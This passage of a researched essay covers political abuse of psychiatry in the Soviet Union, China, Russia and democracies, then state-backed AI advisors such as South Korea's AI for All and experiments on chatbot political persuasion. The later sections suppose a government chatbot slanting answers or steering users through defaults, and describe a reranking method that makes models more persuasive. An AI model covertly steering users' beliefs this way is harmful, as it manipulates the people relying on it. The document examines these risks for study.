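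The psychiatrists wrote for colleagues and had no reason to inflate these figures. But the percentages do not show how many detainees were healthy, and Munro left that question open. Sing Lee and Arthur Kleinman, two psychiatrists who specialise in Chinese mental health, accused him of relying on indirect and biased accounts. Their criticism is fair for some of the later cases but weak against the percentages, which Chinese psychiatrists had published themselves. In 1998 Jia acknowledged that practices similar to the Soviet ones had occurred in parts of China.

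### The same opinions under different leaders

Soviet advisers brought their theories to China in the 1950s, and Chinese forensic psychiatrists studied from Soviet textbooks. But in the earliest known political diagnoses in China, from the early 1960s, psychiatrists mostly used the ordinary label of schizophrenia, sometimes of the paranoid type. A state that controls the examination evidently does not need a special diagnosis like sluggish schizophrenia.

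Chen Lining was a Communist Party member who wrote articles and wall posters attacking the policies of President Liu Shaoqi. Between 1962 and 1966 the authorities put him in mental hospitals seven times, according to a Human Rights Watch history based on Munro's research. In 1963 one psychiatrist recorded Chen's counterrevolutionary statements as a symptom and diagnosed schizophrenia. The following year another doctor found Chen's thinking clear and his answers appropriate, noted that Chen did not understand why he was under investigation, and made the same diagnosis. By January 1967 Mao Zedong had turned against Liu. Red Guards, the young activists of Mao's Cultural Revolution, freed Chen and celebrated him as the "Madman of the New Era".

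Much of Chinese psychiatry continued to practice ordinary medicine in these years. For *Maoism and mental illness* (2022), Baum and Lin read 30 complete case files, more than 1,100 pages, from a hospital in southern China for the years 1969 to 1976, and interviewed former staff. The doctors there regarded mental illness as a scientific matter and treated it mainly with antipsychotic drugs. They tried revolutionary methods only half-heartedly, when local officials insisted, and kept political education mostly for rehabilitation. The senior psychiatrists had trained before the Cultural Revolution, and no academic institution supervised their choice of treatment.

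Thirty files from one hospital are a small sample, and the staff may remember events as milder than they were. But the study is compatible with Munro's findings, because he thought the abuse occurred mainly in forensic psychiatry, where the police bring in the patients. A doctor in a civilian ward could follow the textbook, as long as the police had no interest in the diagnosis.

### Police hospitals and ordinary wards

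In 1987 the Chinese government decided to build a national network of secure hospitals for dangerous mentally ill offenders. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, was to manage them under the name Ankang, meaning "peace and health". Twenty were open by 2000. Munro compares them to the special psychiatric hospitals of the Soviet interior ministry.

Wang Wanxing, a worker, unfurled a banner for human rights and democracy in Tiananmen Square in June 1992. Police psychiatrists diagnosed paranoid psychosis, and he stayed in a police hospital outside Beijing until 1999. After officials pressed his wife and assured her that it would bring him home sooner, she signed documents stating that he was ill. In November 1999 he announced a press conference about his experience, and the police returned him to the same hospital. In 2005 the authorities let him leave for Germany, where two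 Dutch psychiatrists examined him and found no mental illness that could have justified his detention. Like General Grigorenko, he did not get an independent examination that counted until he had left the country.

Local officials also used ordinary hospitals. Xue Jifeng, a labour activist in Henan province, was first sent to one in 1998 after he tried to take legal action against Party officials over a collapsed investment scheme. In December 1999 police detained him for trying to meet other trade unionists, and he was sent to a municipal mental hospital, where staff reportedly force-fed him psychiatric drugs.

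In July 1999 the Chinese government began suppressing Falun Gong, a spiritual movement whose members had staged a large, peaceful demonstration outside the national leadership's headquarters. Supporters abroad compiled details of about 100 named members in mental hospitals. Some estimates were as high as 600, with three deaths. These numbers come from people with a strong interest in the matter, and China did not let in outside psychiatrists who could have checked them.

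At the WPA's congress in Yokohama in August 2002, its member societies voted to send an investigative mission to China, but the mission never took place. After long negotiations, the WPA and the Chinese Society of Psychiatrists agreed on a statement in 2004. It acknowledged that some psychiatrists had mistaken spiritual beliefs for delusions and had misdiagnosed Falun Gong members, but attributed this to poor training rather than systematic abuse. Without a visit, the WPA had no evidence of its own for or against this explanation.

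The WPA had less leverage over China than it had over the Soviet Union in 1989. The Soviet psychiatric society had wanted to rejoin, and the Soviet Foreign Ministry had pushed the inspection through. The Chinese society was already a member, and no part of the Chinese government seems to have needed the visit enough to insist on it.

### The 2013 Mental Health Law

China's first national mental health law took effect in May 2013, after more than two decades of drafting. On paper, it gives patients most of the protections that Soviet patients lacked. Admission is voluntary unless a person with a severe disorder has harmed themselves or others or is in danger of doing so. The law forbids treating people who are not ill, and a person held as a danger to others can ask another institution for a second diagnosis.

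The campaign group Safeguard Defenders examined the cases of 99 people whom the Chinese authorities had put in psychiatric hospitals for political reasons between 2015 and 2021, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China's use of psychiatric hospitals to imprison activists widespread and routine* (2022). Most of the data came from interviews that a Chinese monitoring group had posted online. Many victims are petitioners, who travel to Beijing to complain about local officials. Liu Feiyue, who founded the monitoring group, told Radio Free Asia that an earlier psychiatric record makes it easy for the authorities to commit them again around sensitive dates, such as the annual session of parliament.

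The BBC's *I had anti-government views so they treated me for schizophrenia* used court documents and interviews with patients or their relatives to confirm 59 cases of people being hospitalised after they had protested or challenged the authorities. In 2022 Zhang Junjie protested outside his university against the government's strict Covid lockdowns, holding up a blank sheet of paper as a symbol of censorship. He said doctors told him that his views on the Communist Party and the government meant he must be mentally ill. A May 2024 admission note for the democracy activist Song Zaimin lists his criticism of the Party among the reasons for treating him against his will. Thomas Schulze, president-elect of the WPA, reviewed the notes and said the case "reeks of political abuse".

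The reporters also called five doctors at four hospitals and told them an invented story about a relative whom the police had sent to hospital for anti-government comments. Four of the doctors confirmed that the police sent such patients, and one said the psychiatric department had a type of admission called "troublemakers".

A man the BBC calls Mr Li went to hospital in 2023 after protesting against the local police. The hospital's doctors told him he was not ill. The police then brought in an outside psychiatrist, who diagnosed bipolar disorder, and he stayed for 45 days. Soviet investigators had also sought another opinion on Grigorenko in 1969, after the first found him sane. A right to a second opinion offers little protection if the police can also get one and act on whichever opinion they prefer.

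Mr Li went to court and lost. In the official database of court decisions, the reporters found 112 people who had sued the police, local governments or hospitals over such treatment between 2013 and 2024, and only two had won. About 40% of the plaintiffs had been involved in complaints about the authorities. The database appears to be incomplete, because five cases that the BBC investigated were missing, and the true success rate could be a little higher or lower. Huang Xuetao, a lawyer who helped to draft the law, blames weak checks on the police and a shrinking civil society. A group of citizen journalists collected more than 200 reports of wrongful commitment between 2013 and 2017 and stopped when the authorities arrested its founder.

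Publicity can still embarrass the authorities. Radio Free Asia's *Influencer locked up in psychiatric hospital, prompting social media outrage* (2025) reports that Li Yixue, a video blogger who had accused a police officer of sexual assault, spent 56 days in a mental hospital in 2022. The authorities detained her again in December 2024, after her posts about her hospital stay had spread widely. The police cleared the officer and said she had attempted suicide four times in public. If true, that could be a medical reason to admit her, but outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

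Other cases have had less attention. Asia Democracy Chronicles reported in 2026 on Li Yanli, who had petitioned for unpaid wages. The police sent her to a mental hospital for the third time on 19 December 2025, and she was still there when the article appeared. Ye Jian, a pharmacist who had petitioned over the seizure of land, was in hospital for more than six years.

### Russia's new law and old leadership

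Russia's law on psychiatric care took effect at the start of 1993. Doctors may no longer base a diagnosis solely on a person's disagreement with accepted moral, cultural, political or religious values. A hospital may hold people against their will only if a severe disorder makes them dangerous or helpless, or if they would suffer serious harm without treatment. A panel of psychiatrists must examine the patient within 48 hours, and a judge must then decide the case within five days, at a hearing the patient has a right to attend.

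From 1998 patients could also complain to the European Court of Human Rights, which could hold Russia to its own laws. In 2003 the Court ruled for Tamara Rakevich, whose commitment a Russian court had approved only after 39 days, in breach of Russian law. That protection ended in September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights after its invasion of Ukraine.

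Psychiatric commitment for political reasons had almost stopped by the early 1990s. Van Voren (2014), in *Is there a resumption of political psychiatry in the former Soviet Union?*, lists the abuses that replaced it. Relatives had people declared mentally ill to get control of their property, and criminals bribed psychiatrists for diagnoses that would keep them out of prison. The leaders of Soviet psychiatry stayed in charge of the Russian profession. Most of them withdrew the admission of abuse that had helped the Soviet psychiatric society rejoin the WPA, and spoke instead of isolated "hyperdiagnosis" or academic disagreement.

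The number of political cases began to rise again after 2000 in Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Van Voren wrote that most were local and arose because a regional official wanted to end a dispute or a private opponent could bribe a court. He did not consider them a systematic campaign.

In 2013, a Moscow court ordered compulsory psychiatric treatment for Mikhail Kosenko, who had been at a protest against Vladimir Putin's return to the presidency. The case was national news. Van Voren attributes Kosenko's release from hospital after about six months to international attention, though one early release is weak evidence for this.

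### Opponents of the war in Ukraine

After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia passed censorship laws that made criticizing the war a crime. Reuters' *In Russia dozens of dissenters are held as psychiatric patients* reported in early 2025 that van Voren had documented about 23 political cases in psychiatry a year from then on, up from about five a year between 2015 and 2021. The UN special rapporteur on Russia, Mariana Katzarova, later said that punitive psychiatry had returned as a tool against anti-war voices. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Uses Soviet-Era Psychiatry to Silence Anti-War Voices, UN Report Says* gives the same averages as van Voren, but they probably come from his count, so they don't confirm it independently.

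By June 2026 the Russian legal aid group OVD-Info had counted at least 84 defendants in political cases sent to compulsory treatment since 2022. It counted 63 people still in treatment that month, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increasingly Uses Forced Psychiatric Treatment to Silence Political Dissent*. The Russian outlet Agentstvo had counted 86 two years earlier, but it could not separate real illness from repression, The Moscow Times (2024) reported. Some of the difference between the counts therefore depends on who decides that a case is political.

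Russia now uses psychiatry against political prisoners on a far smaller scale than the Soviet Union did. At the end of June 2026, Political Prisoners Memorial's *Barometer of Repression* (2026) counted 5,567 people deprived of liberty in Russian prosecutions that showed signs of political motivation, including people under house arrest and in compulsory treatment. OVD-Info's 63 patients would be about one in ninety of them. Van Voren estimates that the Soviet authorities diagnosed about a third of all political prisoners as mentally ill. The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of this size.

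APUS, a Russian human rights project, spent two years interviewing prisoners in psychiatric wards, their lawyers, psychiatrists and former prison staff. In Meduza's *Has Russian punitive psychiatry returned?* (2026), two of its researchers, under the pseudonyms Olga and Arina, said that the Soviet system had not come back. The doctors usually worked from a defendant's existing medical history instead of inventing an illness. The state also has simpler tools, such as prison terms and fines. A prosecutor asked for the veteran human rights activist Oleg Orlov to be sent for treatment, but he was not.

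The researchers did find some old practices. Investigators often started the process and told hospitals how harshly to hold someone. Prisoners who challenged an assessment risked having staff use the appeal as evidence that they were ill. Compulsory treatment still has no fixed end, and patients working as orderlies beat other patients in their care. Arina thinks the rise in cases may simply follow the rise in political prosecutions, which is plausible, since cases would increase even if the same share of prosecutions led to psychiatric treatment. Neither researcher could verify much, because the wards are closed to independent observers and medical files are sealed.

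The cases of two women in Krasnoyarsk, Siberia, show how a psychiatric examination can punish somebody even when the doctors find nothing wrong. Yekaterina Fatyanova ran a small opposition newspaper and was charged with discrediting the army over an article she published. She entered a psychiatric hospital for assessment on 28 April 2024 and left on 27 May with a finding that she had no mental disorder. She says she had to resign from her job while she was there and that staff subjected her to a needless gynaecological examination. Olga Suvorova, a campaigner on social issues, went to the same hospital after accusing a police officer of assault. A doctor who had seen her as an outpatient had found signs of a personality disorder, including a "fixation on the desire to help other people". The hospital discharged her after three weeks without a diagnosis.

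Both women had doctors who did not invent an illness on request, unlike in most Soviet cases, but neither could refuse the stay. In late 2024 Dmitry Kutovoy, a member of Russia's psychiatric association, told Index on Censorship that he feared the authorities would press doctors to label activists under a planned law that would give the police access to the records of some psychiatric patients.

The abuse may be worse in Belarus relative to its population of about nine million. Rights groups had counted at least 22 political prisoners in its psychiatric hospitals by November 2026, according to RFE/RL's *Belarus Holding At Least 22 Political Prisoners In Psychiatric Hospitals*. Amnesties and pardons have freed other prisoners but do not cover those in psychiatric hospitals.

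### Exclusion or contact

Van Voren spent years campaigning to expel the Soviet psychiatric society from the WPA, and he believes the campaign worked because Soviet leaders cared about losing face. He says isolation did not hurt ordinary Soviet psychiatrists, who had no contact with foreign colleagues anyway. Russian and Chinese psychiatrists can now have such contact, so exclusion would cut off some of the people reformers want to reach. He proposes instead to train psychiatrists in ethics and human rights and to translate the main documents into their languages.

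His best evidence is his estimate that 80 to 90% of ordinary Russian psychiatrists know no second language. This lets their leaders claim that sluggish schizophrenia is accepted throughout the world. A Russian translation of a foreign diagnostic manual would let any doctor check that claim.

Contact of this kind helps most when doctors sincerely believe something false, as many Soviet psychiatrists seem to have done. It would help less in today's cases. The APUS researchers found few invented diagnoses in Russia. In Mr Li's case in China, the hospital's doctors already knew that he was healthy, and the police found someone who would disagree. Contact also achieves little without access to patients. In the WPA's dealings with China after 2002, an agreed statement about poor training replaced the inspection.

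Exclusion helped to end the Soviet abuse only once a government in Moscow wanted better relations with the West, and the current Russian government has accepted much heavier isolation than expulsion from a medical federation. Protests from abroad have also become rarer and milder than in late Soviet times, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Putin Expands Use of Soviet-Style Punitive Psychiatry Across Russia*, partly because Moscow has closed many of the regional media that used to report cases. Combining exclusion with engagement seems more sensible than either alone, with open contact for individual psychiatrists and membership for national societies only if they admit inspectors.

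### Cases in democracies

In June 1958 Clennon King, a Black minister and college teacher, tried to enrol at the University of Mississippi, which admitted only white students. State police removed him from the campus, and a judge committed him to the state mental hospital for an examination of his sanity. White officials evidently found it convenient to treat the application itself as a sign of madness. His case closely resembles the Soviet ones, in which political acts were also treated as symptoms, except that the hospital's doctors found him sane. He was free after about two weeks.

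In *The Protest Psychosis* (2010), the psychiatrist and historian Jonathan Metzl used decades of hospital records to trace a slower process at Ionia State Hospital, a Michigan institution for the criminally insane. Before the 1960s, its patients with schizophrenia were often white people from rural areas whom doctors considered fairly harmless. During the civil rights era, its doctors increasingly gave the diagnosis to Black men from Detroit, some of whom the police had arrested during protests and unrest. The American diagnostic manual of 1968 described paranoid schizophrenia partly in terms of hostility and aggression. The same year, two psychiatrists published an article on a "protest psychosis" in Black men, which they linked to the ideas of Black Power.

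Metzl argues that the definition of the illness shifted with white Americans' fears, so a doctor could apply it conscientiously and still produce a racial pattern. His evidence comes from one hospital, and he does not describe a plan to lock up activists. Many of the men had committed ordinary crimes. The theory of sluggish schizophrenia worked in a similar way, but no security service arranged the examinations in Michigan.

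Van Voren reports that the Dutch Ministry of Defence falsified psychiatric diagnoses of Fred Spijkers, a social worker it employed and wanted to silence. In 1984 a defective landmine killed one of the ministry's experts, and Spijkers refused to tell the widow that the death was her husband's own fault. He fought the ministry for years, with help from journalists and members of parliament, and in 2002 the state paid him compensation. A government department in a stable democracy was therefore able to obtain false diagnoses, although they became public.

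American psychologists assisted with interrogations after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They did not diagnose dissent, but their professional body adjusted its ethics to suit the state. In 2005 a task force of the American Psychological Association declared it ethical for psychologists to advise on national security interrogations. Most of its voting members had ties to the military or the intelligence agencies. The next year the American Psychiatric Association, a separate body, told its members not to take part directly in interrogations. The Pentagon responded that it would prefer psychologists for the work.

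After the reporter James Risen published evidence of collusion in 2014, the psychologists' association hired a lawyer, David Hoffman, to investigate. His 2015 report concluded that the association's officials had worked with Defense Department officials to keep the ethics rules loose, mainly to stay on good terms with an important employer of psychologists. Hoffman found no proof that the association's officials knew abusive interrogations were still going on, but thought they had avoided finding out. Several people he named rejected his findings and sued for defamation. Weeks after the report, the association's council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations.

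Britain's contested Prevent programme is meant to stop people from becoming terrorists. Since 2015 the law has required public bodies, including health services, to pay regard to this aim, and health staff refer people they are worried about. From 2016 the police and the health service ran hubs in which mental health professionals worked alongside counter-terrorism officers. Medact, a health charity that has campaigned against the programme, argued in 2021 that the hubs blurred the line between care and policing and that Muslims were far more likely than others to end up in them. In 2016 the Royal College of Psychiatrists asked the government to publish the evidence behind the checklist used to judge who was at risk. Prison psychologists had developed the checklist from work with convicted extremists.

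Ministers defend Prevent as safeguarding, like protecting a child from grooming. A referral is not a criminal sanction, and the support that may follow is voluntary. They can also point to the danger of doing too little. The teenager who murdered three girls in Southport in 2024 had been referred to Prevent three times, and an official review found that staff had closed his case too early. The evidence does not suggest that Prevent staff diagnose people as ill because of their opinions or detain them for it. The fair criticism is that a patient who knows a nurse may report a remark about politics or religion has a reason to keep quiet, and that people referred by mistake cannot easily find out what officials have recorded about them.

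### The conditions that recur

Political abuse of psychiatry does not require a special diagnosis, since Chinese doctors used ordinary schizophrenia and Russian doctors now rely on old medical records. It also does not require that only one school of psychiatry be permitted. Van Voren holds that systematic abuse is limited to states that impose a single view of the world. The cases here fit this, because those in democracies were isolated or milder. East Germany was such a state but did not abuse psychiatry systematically.

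In the cases of wrongful detention, the police in Moscow and Beijing, or officials defending segregation in Mississippi, arranged the examination and had an interest in its outcome. The law also let them treat speech or peaceful protest as a crime or a danger before any doctor was involved. The person concerned could not obtain a second opinion that bound the authorities. China's 2013 law and Russia's 1992 law both tried to fix this last problem, but left the police with other ways to get what they wanted.

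Open societies differed mostly in how quickly mistakes were corrected, which depended on how visible they were. King's name and dispute were public, and doctors could refuse to cooperate, so he was free within weeks. Spijkers needed about eighteen years because the false diagnoses were in the files of the ministry he was fighting. The psychologists' rules lasted ten years, although a rival profession publicly took the opposite position after one year, and ended only when a journalist obtained private emails.

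No court or newspaper stopped what happened at Ionia. Each patient had a plausible diagnosis, and a lawyer who won one man's release would not have helped the next patient. The pattern became clear only when a historian compared hundreds of files from different decades, after the hospital had closed.

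## The AI advisors that governments provide

Chatbot conversations happen one at a time, so a slant that runs through all of them is hard to see in any single one, as with the patient files at Ionia. A slant would matter most in a service that people consult often and on many subjects. Few governments offer such a service yet, but South Korea plans to give its whole population a chatbot for questions of almost any kind. Other leading countries have concentrated on guidance about official services, tools for civil servants or computing capacity, according to Jang Yu-mi's *"Different from Foreign Governments"* (2026), an analysis for ZDNet Korea.

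### Assistants for official services

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services. It retrieves guidance from GOV.UK, the government's website, and a commercial language model uses that guidance to write replies. People choose whether to use it, and the guidance stays online for those who don't.

The Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, published the results of its first trial of the chatbot in January 2024. Nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, and just under 65% were satisfied. But the service judged that the answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK, and the model had made up a few of them. Some users underestimated the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

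A larger trial in late 2024, for up to 15,000 business users, used a model from OpenAI. The trial's designers added guardrails (rules that block certain kinds of answer), partly to keep the model from taking political positions. In January 2026 the government chose another American company, Anthropic, to build an assistant that would guide job seekers through the support available to them.

In September 2025, Ukraine opened public testing of Diia.AI, the assistant for Diia, its portal and app for digital documents and government services. Besides explaining services, the assistant could produce an income certificate from official records when a logged-in user asked for one in the chat. It ran on Google's Gemini model. At the end of 2025, Poland added an assistant to mObywatel, its digital identity app. The assistant answers questions about documents and official procedures and runs on PLLuM,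 a Polish language model that a group of the country's research institutions developed with public money.

These services are useful because official guidance is long and scattered, and someone who has just lost a job or a parent may not know which page to look for.

### South Korea's AI for All

The South Korean government announced AI for All in July 2026. Koh (2026), in *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*, on the government's own website, gives two aims: to rely less on foreign AI services and to narrow the digital divide. Foreign companies limit free use of their chatbots, and they can raise prices or withdraw a service when they like. Officials also compare the ability to use AI to arithmetic and to reading Hangeul, the Korean alphabet, and warn that unequal access could widen economic and social divisions, as Jane Han (2026) reports in *Can AI be a public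 utility?*

President Lee Jae-myung has since stressed national security. At a cabinet meeting on 1 December he cited a security breach involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and said that "our data should be managed by us, utilised by us", according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026).

In July, ministry officials told An Se-jun (*"AI for All": Beta in September, Service in December*, 2026) that the scheme has two parts. One is a general chatbot, comparable to ChatGPT, for everyday questions, searches and writing. The other is an agent, which can act as well as answer. It is meant to find public services that suit a person, notify them in advance, check whether they qualify and apply on their behalf. The basic functions of both were to be free and unlimited, although companies could charge for extra features or carry advertising on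 them.

On 28 August the government chose three groups of companies to run the service. They are led by the telecoms firms SK Telecom and KT and by Kakao, which owns the country's main messaging app. Nam (2026) describes their plans in *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*. Kakao will put its service inside the messenger, so users won't have to install anything. KT's service, Ieum, combines search with public services, education, finance and shopping. SK Telecom will also offer its assistant by phone call and text message, which should help older people who find apps difficult.

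At least half of each group's service must run on Korean models that meet the government's standard of independent development. At least 30% must run on models made by other Korean companies. The two requirements can overlap, so a company without its own model can meet both by using another Korean firm's. Foreign models may fill gaps, such as very hard reasoning or work with images and sound. Officials were considering measuring the shares by the amount of text each model produces.

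Having three competing services should make it harder to bias all the answers at once, but the three are not fully independent. According to the model lists in Han Kwangbeom (2026), *SKT, Kakao, and KTCorporation Emerge as Final Winners of "AI for Everyone"*, SK Telecom's group shares the model Motif 3 with KT's group and the model K-EXAONE 2.0 with Kakao's. A bias in either model would reach two of the three services. All three groups also depend on the same ministry for money.

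The government provided 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips for 2026 and has budgeted 250 billion won for 2027. According to an official in An's *Will "AI for All" Be Tied Together?* (2026), about 170 billion would pay for computing (based on the cost of renting some 2,000 B200 chips), 30 billion would go directly to the three groups in equal shares, and 50 billion would support the development of agents. The government will probably divide the computing money according to how much each service is used. In July an official also suggested that the ministry might replace a company whose service attracted very few users.

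The ministry reasons that people will abandon a poor service. Continued use is a sensible test of whether a service is convenient, but a weaker test of whether its answers are true, because people may also return to a chatbot that flatters them. SK Telecom, KT and Kakao each aim for five million monthly users by the end of 2026. Even if nobody used more than one service, that would be 15 million people, fewer than three in ten of South Korea's 51 million residents.

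### The launch and the question of price

*SKT, KT and Kakao Begin "AI for All" Beta* (Yoo Sun-hee, 2026) reports that a closed trial began on 16 October. The services had not launched publicly by 5 December. The Korea Herald (2026), in *AI services developed under gov't-led project*, reported that the companies were doing final reviews before a launch on 15 December.

Two weeks before the launch, President Lee and his science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, still described the price differently. Bae promised a free service almost as good as the paid ones from abroad, while Lee told the cabinet that people treat free things as cheap. Choi Ki-chang (2026), in *Lee "Opposes Free Service"*, reports that Lee preferred a fee that users would get back, perhaps in local currency, or vouchers that would make the companies compete. Lee also wanted greater rewards for frequent users, since their use produces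 data for training the models. He has called payment for sharing such data a "data dividend".

A data dividend would let people share in the value of the data they provide. It would also give them a reason to talk to a state-backed advisor more often and to let others keep records of what they say. The companies, not the ministry, will hold the data. They may use it with the user's consent or after removing identifying details, and the ministry says it will closely monitor this use.

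### An agent that knows its user's circumstances

The companies are starting cautiously. KT's trial covered subjects such as the weather, shares, cars, housing and government policy. For public support schemes, the software would explain who qualified and link to the official portal. An's *From Travel Search to Booking and Reminders* (2026) reports that KT would at first explain how to complete a form, leaving out most personal identifiers, because an agent that misunderstood a request might book something the user did not want. KT plans a single login for its own and its partners' services in the first half of 2027.

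Kakao's plans depend more on personal details. Its product lead told a company conference that users could give their location and circumstances and ask which welfare benefits suited them (Jung Yu-rim, 2026, *"Tell Me Which Welfare Benefits Suit Me"*). From 2027, people may be able to set up their own agents by describing a task, such as arranging a health check. SK Telecom's group intends to handle identity checks, applications and payments for its users.

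For people who miss out on benefits they have never heard of, this could be the most valuable part of the scheme, but it also makes mistakes more harmful. In October the opposition lawmaker Kim Jang-gyeom asked who would compensate an elderly person whom the service misinformed about the basic pension. Seo and An (2026), in *Who Compensates for Harm from "AI for All" Errors?*, report that Kim drew on parliamentary research that found the state could hardly compensate users directly. Kim warned that the scheme's name might still lead people to expect compensation from the state. This resembles the British finding about the GOV.UK name, but in South Korea private companies would be responsible for the errors.

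The ministry responded in November with a plan to state in the terms of use that the companies must handle claims. Seo Hyo-bin (2026), in *Government to Put Liability for "AI for All" Harm in Terms of Use*, reports that the ministry was also considering giving users access to their own records, so they could prove what the service had told them. That would help somebody who lost money through a wrong answer, but a person who received a slanted answer would have no reason to look at the record.

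### Whether the advisor should discuss politics

People will ask a general chatbot political questions whether or not its designers want them to. On 1 December Lee Jun-seok, a lawmaker from the small Reform Party, called for the lowest level of guardrails on political and social questions in AI for All (Song Ki-wook, 2026, *No "Guardrails" on Political and Social Questions*). He argued that China already supplied enough AI that avoids politics (Lee Won-yul, 2026, *China Is Enough for an AI Silent on Politics*).

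He has a good point, because a public advisor that avoids every awkward subject leaves people less informed, and officials could decide what counts as awkward. But fewer guardrails would not prevent slanted answers, which are harder to notice than refusals. The chatbot in the British trial could avoid political positions without losing much usefulness, since its users had come with questions about running a business. A chatbot that offers to discuss anything cannot avoid them as easily.

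### Other state-backed chatbots

Saudi Arabia's general chatbot is under closer state ownership than South Korea's. Humain, an AI company owned by the country's sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain Chat in August 2025 on its own Arabic model, ALLaM, and promoted it as fluent in Islamic culture and values. People who want a chatbot that understands their language and religion may well welcome it, but one state-owned company both trains the model and writes its instructions.

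Other governments pay for access to commercial products. Estonia's AI Leap programme began giving secondary school pupils and their teachers access to AI tools in September 2025, including a version of ChatGPT for education. Singapore announced in its 2026 budget that citizens who took selected AI courses would get six months of free access to premium AI tools. These governments choose the supplier but do not normally write the answers, so their influence comes mostly from that choice and the contract.

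Mental health chatbots are the government-provided AI advisors closest to psychiatry. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Singapore's public mental health website, mindline.sg, offered a chatbot from the company Wysa that visitors could use anonymously. Wysa's software mainly chose among replies that its staff had written in advance, so clinicians could inspect everything it might say. In England, some National Health Service therapy providers use a chatbot from the company Limbic to collect information from people who refer themselves for treatment. People tell both chatbots things they would once have told only a doctor or a friend.

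### Why general advisors raise the question of influence

The AI for All row describes the service as planned. The other rows describe services at launch or during trials, and later versions may differ. The fifth column names each service's operator, which writes the system prompt.

| Service | Who owns the model | Topics | Personal records | Who can change its instructions | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
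| AI for All (South Korea) | Mostly Korean companies | Almost anything, plus public services | Planned for the agent, with limited use at first | The three company groups, under agreements with the ministry | Two rival services and foreign chatbots |
| GOV.UK Chat (UK) | OpenAI in the 2024 trial | Published government guidance | No | The Government Digital Service | The website itself |
| Diia.AI (Ukraine) | Google | Government services | Yes, to issue documents | The digital ministry | The rest of the Diia portal |
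| mObywatel assistant (Poland) | Polish research institutions | Documents and procedures | General answers only | The digital ministry | Official websites and offices |
| Humain Chat (Saudi Arabia) | A state-owned company | Almost anything | What users type | The same company | Other chatbots |

Most questions to a government service assistant have a settled answer. Someone who asks how long a passport takes to renew can check the reply on the official page, and an outsider can test the assistant with a list of such questions. An assistant could still steer people, for example by explaining a disability benefit correctly but leaving out the right to appeal, which would save the state money. But anyone who knows the rules could spot the omission.

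Suppose instead that a nurse asks a general advisor whether to join a strike at a public hospital, or which party's pension plan would leave her better off. No official page settles these questions, and the government has an interest in what she decides. Two careful advisors might give her different answers, so a slanted reply would be hard to tell from an honest judgement. She may also already trust the service if it has been right about her taxes for a year.

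An agent can also steer people by turning a preference into a default. If a 58-year-old man has just lost his job, for example, an agent with this information could propose one retraining course and offer to enrol him on the spot. This would make retraining easier to choose than early retirement, without any argument that it was better. The suggestion might be excellent advice, but he could not easily tell whether the agent made it for his benefit or because the ministry had places to fill.

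South Koreans will be free to ignore AI for All, and many may prefer foreign chatbots. A Kakao executive conceded in September that Korean services would struggle to beat American ones on performance alone for now. But AI for All would be harder to ignore if the agent became by far the easiest way to claim a benefit. People could still take their political questions elsewhere, but they would have to keep a second service for that and remember to use it.

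## How far conversational AI changes beliefs and behaviour

The influence of a slanted AI advisor would depend on how far conversation with an AI can change what people think and do. Since 2024, researchers have tested this in a series of large experiments, mostly on political opinions. None of those described here used a government's own advisor, but several gave a chatbot the kind of hidden instructions that a government could write.

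### How a persuasion experiment works

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments on AI persuasion, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100 and were then randomly assigned to a treatment or control group. People in the treatment group exchanged between two and ten messages with a chatbot instructed to persuade them to agree with the statement. No chatbot tried to persuade people in the control group. Everyone then rated the statement again.

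Researchers assign participants at random because people who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot may already be more open to changing their minds. They include a control group because ratings can drift when people answer the same question twice. The persuasion effect is the difference in average agreement between the two groups at the end. If average agreement goes from 50 to 61 after the persuasive chat and from 50 to 51 in the control group, the effect is ten points. Some researchers ask the question again weeks or months later.

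The average effect in this study was 9.4 points. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the same model wrote.

People are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during the 2024 American presidential election and published the results in *Nature*. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her. The same team also tested a less partisan subject, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. A chatbot arguing for the measure raised support among sceptics by nearly fifteen points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. A government advisor would probably have most influence on questions that people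 haven't thought much about and on which they don't already follow a party position.

AEI puts the effect of the Harris chatbot at roughly four times that of an average political advertisement. But a direct comparison by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found no such advantage. In two experiments with 10,417 people, some participants talked to a chatbot while others watched a video of a human advocate or a real campaign advertisement, and the videos worked about as well as the chatbot.

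### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues compared 19 models to find out what made them persuasive. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Post-training made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size but with different post-training were 3.5 points apart.

The researchers also built a method for making models more persuasive. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot then wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasion effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, matching a much larger commercial model. A government with a modest budget could therefore have a very persuasive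 advisor without access to the most advanced models.

The researchers also tested eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, a technique campaigners use on doorsteps, and appeals to the person's moral values both did worse than that basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

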